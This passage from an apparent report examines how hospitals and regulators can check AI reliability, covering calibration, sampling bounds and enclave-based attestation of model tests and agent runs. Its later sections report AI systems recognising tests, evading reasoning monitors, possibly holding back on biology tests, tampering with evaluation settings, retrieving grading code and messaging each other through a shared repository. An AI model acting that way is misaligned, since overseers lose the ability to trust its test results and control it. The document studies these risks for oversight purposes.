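and a tool like Lean can prove that the code meets it. Several companies are training AI to do this for ordinary software. But Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, points out that someone must first write down how the program should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong in use. A case discussed on Hacker News shows both limits of such proofs. A researcher examined formally verified code and found two bugs, neither of them in what the proofs covered. One was a way to crash the program that no specification had ruled out, and the other was in the runtime underneath.

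### Sources and second opinions

When a model cites a source, a reader can ask whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim and whether it is correct. Software can answer the first question by looking the source up, and a person or another model can answer the second by reading the passage. The third is much harder. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, a single outdated document turned most of GPT-5.5's correct medical answers into wrong ones. A citation check would presumably have passed most of those wrong answers, because the document was genuine and said what the model repeated. A real paper may also be about something slightly different from the claim, which is easy to miss if the reader checks only that the link works.

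Another approach is to ask a second model. If each model is wrong on 8% of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on

$$0.08 \times 0.08 = 0.0064$$

or 0.64% of questions. But if the second model repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both are wrong on 4%, and agreement is much weaker evidence. Models often learn from the same websites, so shared errors are likely. Every model that reads a patient note with the wrong weight in it will also start from the same wrong number.

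*Beyond Compilation* used two judges from different companies, and Gemini-2.5-Pro accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Zhang and colleagues caution that this agreement isn't independent confirmation. On a separate sample, their criterion agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases. It did worse on the newest models, where nearly all the rejections they reviewed were the judge's mistakes. A hospital that used an old model to check a better one might therefore spend most of its review time on false alarms.

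### Stated confidence

A model can also say how sure it is. Its confidence is calibrated if

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{stated confidence} = c) = c$$

so that, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. To test this, someone groups a model's past answers by stated confidence and counts the correct ones in each group. It takes many answers with known results, and nobody can test a single statement of confidence.

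Training can damage calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' paper on hallucination reprints a result from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the model's average gap between confidence and accuracy was under one percentage point after pretraining and about seven points after post-training. GPT-4 is an old model, and its confidence was measured from internal probabilities rather than from what it said, so a hospital would have to measure calibration on its own system.

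Good calibration on average can hide a dangerous group. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every dose. It is right for 95% of patients with healthy kidneys, who make up six in every seven, and for 60% of the others:

$$\tfrac{6}{7} \times 0.95 + \tfrac{1}{7} \times 0.60 = 0.90$$

Although the model is perfectly calibrated overall, a doctor who relies on that calibration for a patient with kidney failure will misjudge the risk by a factor of four.

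### Human review

Often the only check available is review by a person who knows the subject. This can work well. OpenAI had outside mathematicians check its model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about points at equal distances, and the mathematicians also wrote a paper explaining the argument. But review is slow and rarely conclusive. After Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the densest way to stack spheres in 1998, twelve referees spent four years on it and reported that they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales then had the proof checked by machine, which took until 2014.

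Reviewers also disagree with each other. The three reviewers in *Beyond Compilation* judged the same translations without seeing the AI judges' grades, and each pair agreed on 75.9% to 91.1% of cases. Tao adds that bad writing used to reveal bad mathematicians, but AI writes convincingly whether it is right or wrong.

A further problem is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when they would have reached a different answer alone. A pharmacist who has approved 300 correct doses from a model that day may well approve the next one even if it is wrong. One remedy is for the pharmacist to work out the dose before seeing the model's answer.

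The hospital can also measure how many errors its reviewers miss by planting wrong doses in their queue, with a safeguard to stop any from reaching a patient. If the reviewers catch 180 out of 200, they miss 10%. If the model gets the dose wrong in 8% of notes, about 0.8% of notes would then pass review with a wrong dose, or 80 a day in a hospital group that sends 10,000 notes a day. The real figure could be higher, because planted errors may be easier to spot than the model's own.

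### What 3,000 clean trials show

Many tasks have no checker that can run on every answer. The remaining option is to take a sample of the model's answers, work out the correct answers independently and count the errors.

Suppose the model makes no errors in $n$ trials. If its true error rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

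$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Any higher error rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time.

| Trials with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Wrong answers a day this still allows, at 10,000 notes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

If a system makes no errors in 3,000 trials, the result supports the claim that its error rate is below 0.1%. A single error in those trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%. If pharmacists need five minutes to work out each dose, 3,000 trials take 250 hours of their time. Supporting a claim of "below 0.01%" takes 30,000 error-free trials, or 2,500 hours.

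The bound also assumes that the pharmacists notice every error. If they miss half, it doubles to $6/n$.

A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. If the provider changes the weights, the hidden instructions or the reference library, testing has to start over, even if the new version is better.

The bound also holds only for questions of the same kind as those tested. If 2% of the 3,000 notes came from patients with kidney failure, the model has had only 60 error-free trials on such patients, and the bound for them is 5%. The test gives no bound for newborns if it included none. If the 3,000 notes were ten near-identical notes for each of 300 patients, they would be worth little more than 300 trials, and the bound would be closer to 1%. A random sample also gives no bound for inputs chosen by an attacker.

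### Which parts of a dose can be recomputed?

A suggested dose depends on several claims, and the hospital can check some of them without trusting the model. Checking is easier if the model returns the drug, the patient's weight, the kidney result and the rule it applied along with the dose.

| Part of the suggestion | How to check it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The arithmetic | A short program recomputes it | Very little |
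| The dose per kilogram and the maximum | Look them up in the hospital's drug reference | The reference may be out of date |
| The patient's weight | Compare it with the last visit, or weigh the patient again | The scales |
| Kidney function | Recompute it from the laboratory result | The result may be old, or the formula may suit the patient badly |
| Clashes with other medicines | Search a database | The patient's list may be incomplete |
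| Whether this drug and this dose suit the patient | A doctor's or pharmacist's judgement | The judgement |

For a 10 kg child and a drug given at 0.5 mg per kilogram, the program in the first row calculates 5 mg and blocks a model's suggestion of 50 mg. The program is short enough to test thoroughly, or even to prove correct, and it can run on the hospital's own computer. But if a clerk has typed the child's weight as 100 kg, the program also calculates 50 mg and allows the suggestion. Checking the maximum dose might catch that mistake, and weighing the child on working scales would.

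This makes the model's job smaller, but the model still has to read a page of hurried notes and pick out the facts that matter, which the program can't do. It can overlook a sentence about an allergy, and recomputing the dose wouldn't reveal the omission, so someone would have to read the note to catch it.

The last row is the hardest. A frail patient with failing kidneys may need a lower starting dose than the reference gives, and how much lower depends on how the doctor weighs the risk of side effects against the risk of undertreating the illness. One good doctor might choose 3 mg and another 4 mg. The hospital can still use sampling, but a panel would first have to decide which doses count as wrong, and the 3/n bound would then apply to how often the model's dose falls outside the panel's accepted range.

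## Can security tools carry evidence that a model is reliable?

If pharmacists test a model on 3,000 notes and find no errors, the error bound from the 3/n rule applies only to the version they tested. Attestation can show whether that version is still the one in use. It can also show outsiders that the test took place as described, which matters when the model's owner won't release the weights and the tester won't release the questions.

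### Attaching a score to a model

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a way to do both with trusted execution environments. They assume that the model provider keeps its weights secret, that the auditor shares the test only with a regulator, and that everything runs on a cloud machine nobody trusts.

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and test data.
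2. An enclave starts, and the provider and the auditor each check its attestation.
3. The provider encrypts the model for the enclave, and the auditor does the same with the code and data. Neither sees the other's files.
4. The enclave decrypts and hashes everything, then runs the test in a sandbox. This stops malicious code in the model or the test from interfering with the enclave's own program.
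5. The enclave reduces the results to one score, signs a statement linking the score to the hashes, and publishes it in a public registry.
6. When the provider offers the model to users, a new enclave downloads that statement, hashes the model it has received and shuts down if the hashes differ.
7. The user's software checks the new enclave's attestation and sends an encrypted prompt. The reply comes with a second signed statement.

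With $M$ as the model, $C$ and $D$ as the test code and data, $R$ as the score, $x$ as the prompt and $y$ as the reply, the two statements are roughly

$$a_1 = \text{Sign}\big(H(M),\, H(C, D),\, R\big)$$

$$a_2 = \text{Sign}\big(H(M),\, x,\, y,\, R\big)$$

The hash $H(M)$ appears in both and connects the reply to the test. (The paper's pseudocode leaves $R$ out of the first signature, although the text includes it. A real system would need it, because a provider could otherwise attach any score to a genuine pair of hashes.)

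If the model suggests 50 mg when the right dose is 5 mg, the hospital can take $a_2$ to the regulator as evidence that the audited model gave that answer. The procedure also catches honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

An optional compression step weakens the link between the test score and the model being served. If the full model is too big for the enclave, the provider can have an enclave compress it and sign a statement that the small copy came from the large one. The provider may then test the small copy and serve the large one, so users get a score for a different model. A hospital would do better to require that the tested and served models have the same hash.

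### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, without a GPU, using a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries) and ToxicChat (messages that may provoke toxic replies).

| | Enclave | No enclave, same number of cores | No enclave, same hourly price | GPU, 16-bit model |
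|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

At the prices in the table, the enclave run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run. The paper's summary gives a figure of 21.7 times, but that matches the processor run without an enclave. Most of the extra cost comes from not using a GPU, since the enclave was only about 10% slower than the same number of cores without one.

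More recent work suggests that a GPU removes most of the problem. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) ran MMLU on three small models using an Intel TDX enclave with an NVIDIA H100. Hashing and attestation took 0.9–2.5% of the total time with the test data in memory, and 7.7–11.2% with it on disk. Those figures exclude the enclave's own overhead, which is typically a few per cent for tuned inference.

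### From training data to answers

PAL\*M can also sign statements about how someone prepared a data set, trained a model on it, and fine-tuned or compressed the model. Like Bursell's proposed training certificates, these statements connect an answer to the data behind it, but the chain of statements also includes the model's test score.

Large data sets make this harder. They don't fit in the enclave's memory, so they stay on a disk that the machine's owner controls, and the training program reads records from it in random order. The owner could alter a record after someone had hashed the file. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it, and multiplies the results together:

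$$H(D) = \prod_i h(d_i \,\|\, i) \pmod q$$

Here $d_i$ is record number $i$, $\|$ joins the record to its number, and $q$ is a very large prime. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so reading the records in random order doesn't affect the hash. Including each record's number reveals whether someone has swapped two records.

This takes about 2.5 milliseconds per record. It accounted for about 5.5% of the time to train a small model, GPT-2, but well over a third of the time for simple jobs such as preparing the data. Signing a single exchange with Llama-3.1-8B raised the total time from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, mainly because the system had to hash the weights first. Over a session of 50 prompts, the extra work took about 11% of the total time.

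### One decision at a time

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies attestation to individual decisions. Suppose a public agency uses a model to help score grant proposals. The agency wants to hide the scoring rules so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to the model, but a rejected applicant may want proof that the agency followed those rules.

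In Bicakci's design, the agency commits in advance to the hashes of the approved model, scoring rules and prompt. For each proposal, the enclave signs a record containing the hash of the submitted file, the hash of a cleaned-up version, the configuration that ran, the scores and the time. An appeals board can then check that nobody swapped the model, altered the proposal or changed the scores afterwards.

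The cleaning step removes hidden text that might contain instructions to the model, and logs anything suspicious. It runs outside the enclave, so the board would have to repeat it on the original file to be sure it removed nothing else.

Bicakci describes an architecture, with no prototype or measurements, and acknowledges that attestation would only confirm that the agency applied its scoring rules consistently, even if those rules favour a certain style of proposal. The agency would also have a conflict of interest if it maintained its own list of approved hashes, so Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep it. A human panel makes the final decision and logs its disagreements with the model, and that log might be the best evidence of whether the scores are any good.

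### Every step of an agent's run

An agent takes many actions before it gives an answer, and a score from an earlier test doesn't show which actions it took this time. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) attests each action. It is designed for regulatory sandboxes, the supervised test environments that the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up.

Before the agent reads any outside material, a planning model turns the user's request into a list of expected actions, permitted system calls, relevant privacy laws and conditions for stopping. A monitor inside the enclave compares each action with this list, blocks any that don't fit, and records the result. With $m_i$ as the hash of entry $i$, the record works like this:

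$$c_i = H(c_{i-1} \,\|\, i \,\|\, m_i)$$

Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so deleting or reordering an entry changes the last value. The hardware signs that last value along with a hash of the record's structure, so one signature covers the whole run. The checks and signatures added less than 1% to the running time.

In tests with simulated tools, the monitor blocked every unexpected tool call the agents attempted, which is true almost by definition because it blocks whatever isn't on the list. It would also block harmless improvisation, such as trying a second archive when the file of kidney tests won't open. Some forbidden system calls happen inside a tool, where the monitor can't detect them. The monitor alone stopped 74% of forbidden system calls, and KNOX needed restrictions in the operating system to stop the rest. The hardware signature doesn't directly confirm that those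 restrictions were on.

Compliance with privacy law is harder to check, and KNOX uses another language model to judge it. The judge model caught every unlawful disclosure by two of the three agents but only 81.8% of those by the third, and it blocked between 4% and 10% of lawful ones. A signed record marked "compliant" therefore proves to a regulator only that the judge model reached that verdict, which could be wrong. An agent could also make every expected tool call, break no law and still recommend 50 mg.

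| Design | What the signatures connect | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits | Model, test, score and reply | Prototype with one small model, no GPU |
| PAL\*M | Data, training, model, score and reply | Prototype with small models on a GPU |
| Bicakci's grant design | Submitted file, approved configuration and scores | Architecture only |
| KNOX | Request, permitted actions, and each action with its verdict | Prototype with simulated tools |

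### What the hospital learns from a signed score

If nobody has broken or forged the attestation, a hospital using Attestable Audits learns that the model with this hash scored $R$ on the test with that hash, and that the same model wrote this reply. Without the attestation, the hospital would have to trust the provider on both points. To conclude that a dose the model recommends is probably right, the hospital also has to assume that the test measures the task, that its own use resembles the test, and that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

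The first assumption can easily be false. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and a single score could hide poor results in pharmacology. On 500 questions, chance alone also moves the score by about 2.2 percentage points, and signing the score doesn't make it more precise.

A provider could exploit that variation by publishing only its best score. If it tests 20 equally good versions of a model, and each score varies independently by those 2.2 points, the best will typically be about 4 points above the average. The provider can publish that score with a genuine signature. The registry could prevent this by recording the start of every run, before anyone knows the score.

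Scores also depend on the software around the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models and 62.7% with the standard set-up, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Attestation can help because the two set-ups would have different hashes, but someone still has to check which set-up the provider used and decide which is closer to the hospital's own system.

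That is part of the second assumption, as is the difference between tidy test questions and hurried notes. The hospital's version may also have different hidden instructions, tools or settings, and the model's hash covers none of these. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, thinks attestation may be most likely to fail through such omissions. An operator can change a model's behaviour through a start-up option that nobody included in the measurement, without breaking any cryptography. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says more broadly of its own tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

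### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it has worked out that it is being tested. Let $g$ be the share of test cases it recognises, $a$ its rate of misbehaviour in those cases and $b$ its rate in the others. The test then measures

$$g\,a + (1-g)\,b$$

If a model recognises 90% of test cases as tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves in 5% of the rest, its measured misbehaviour rate is 0.5%. In ordinary use, where it doesn't suspect a test, the rate is 5%. An enclave would still produce a valid signature for the 0.5% result.

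These numbers are invented, but the problem occurs in real models. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which already showed many. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes OpenAI's November 2026 system card, the newer model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The AI newsletter Transformer reports that the research group Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and concluded that, given the model's test awareness, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" either way.

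In 2025, Anthropic tried to measure directly how test awareness affects a model's behaviour. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how researchers suppressed the parts of the model's internal activity that seemed to represent fake or suspicious situations. Misbehaviour rose in some cases, but the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so test awareness explained only part of its improvement.

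The effect doesn't always make a model look better than it is. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reasoned about how they would be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. This suggests that such tests are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often one of them will misbehave. Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra held back on some biology tests, where OpenAI's own results showed little progress and one outside evaluator found large improvements. This is a guess, and OpenAI and the outside evaluator may have measured different things.

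Enclaves can stop a dishonest provider from spotting test questions and sending only those to its best model. But the model has to read the questions, so an enclave can't stop it from recognising a test. The hospital could make its test harder to recognise by using real notes with known doses and mixing them into ordinary requests. Recognising a test probably matters less for dosing than for honesty or obedience, since there is no obvious reason a model would calculate more carefully for an examiner than for a doctor.

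### Protecting the test from the model

A capable agent may be able to interfere with its own test. According to OpenAI, agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code in July 2026. A score from a compromised test is weak evidence that a model is reliable, even if everyone involved is honest.

In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card warns that a model used for research could alter evaluation code or results in ways that look like ordinary work. If the changes passed review, they could undermine the safety measures for later models.

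An attested test reveals if an agent changes the grading code after the auditor has approved it, because the hash no longer matches. But if the agent helped write the code and slipped in a flaw before approval, the hash still matches and the enclave signs the inflated score. Someone therefore has to review the grader and then keep it where the model under test can't write to it.

OpenAI has since tightened its isolation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and regularly has its strongest models try to break out and to contact agents they should be isolated from. Contact between agents matters because one that learns how a test works can pass that information to the others. Agents had used an internal software repository as a message board during testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances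 of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*.

### Secrecy and scrutiny

Developers keep weights secret to protect their investment and stop misuse, and testers keep questions secret so that developers can't train on them. These are good reasons, but together the two practices leave outsiders with little to study. Doctors and researchers found that more than a quarter of the answers in MedCalc-Bench were wrong, which they could do only because the test was open to them. If it had been private, a model could have received a score with a valid signature even though the answer key was faulty.

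Engadget quotes OpenAI as saying that decisions about AI should rest on evidence that people outside the companies "can examine for themselves". Supporters of enclaves argue that enclaves allow this without forcing anyone to publish secrets. The provider never sees the questions, the auditor never sees the weights, and anybody can verify the score. In principle, the auditor's code could also analyse the weights directly, which an outsider can't do through an ordinary chat service.

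Attestable Audits releases only one aggregate result, because a dishonest auditor could use audit code with unrestricted output to extract the model's weights. That result is enough to check a claim such as "fewer than 3% of replies were toxic", but researchers usually find unexpected problems by reading the failures, which the auditor can't see. Showing the auditor a sample of wrong answers would help, but it would also reveal a little more about the model and the test.

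Gloria Z, who wrote on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds the case for enclaves compelling and goes through the objections in detail. Gloria Z is undecided about whether an audit can work while the weights stay hidden. Hiding them might do no harm if they are just numbers that go into known arithmetic. But real inference software is complicated, and an auditor who sees only part of the system may not be able to tell whether the software is correct.

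Gloria Z thinks the most serious objection concerns the chips. An auditor can read and rebuild open-source software, but has to trust the manufacturer about how the hardware works. Whoever controls the manufacturer's signing keys could in principle produce valid attestations for tests that never happened. A hospital can probably accept this risk, since Intel and NVIDIA have little to gain from faking a dosing trial. Two governments checking each other's compliance with a treaty might not, especially if all the chipmakers are in one country. Open chip designs such as OpenTitan would make the hardware easier to inspect, but factories and supply chains are still opaque.

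An attestation covers a single virtual machine, and the same computer could be running a second one with an untested model. This hardly affects the hospital, which only needs to know which model is answering its own questions. But it adds a difficulty for a regulator who wants to be sure that a data centre runs only approved models, because the regulator would have to account for all of the centre's computing power. In Gloria Z's rough example, someone who diverted 1% of a centre with 10,000 GPUs would reach $10^{24}$ operations, a limit in one proposed treaty, in about 100 days.
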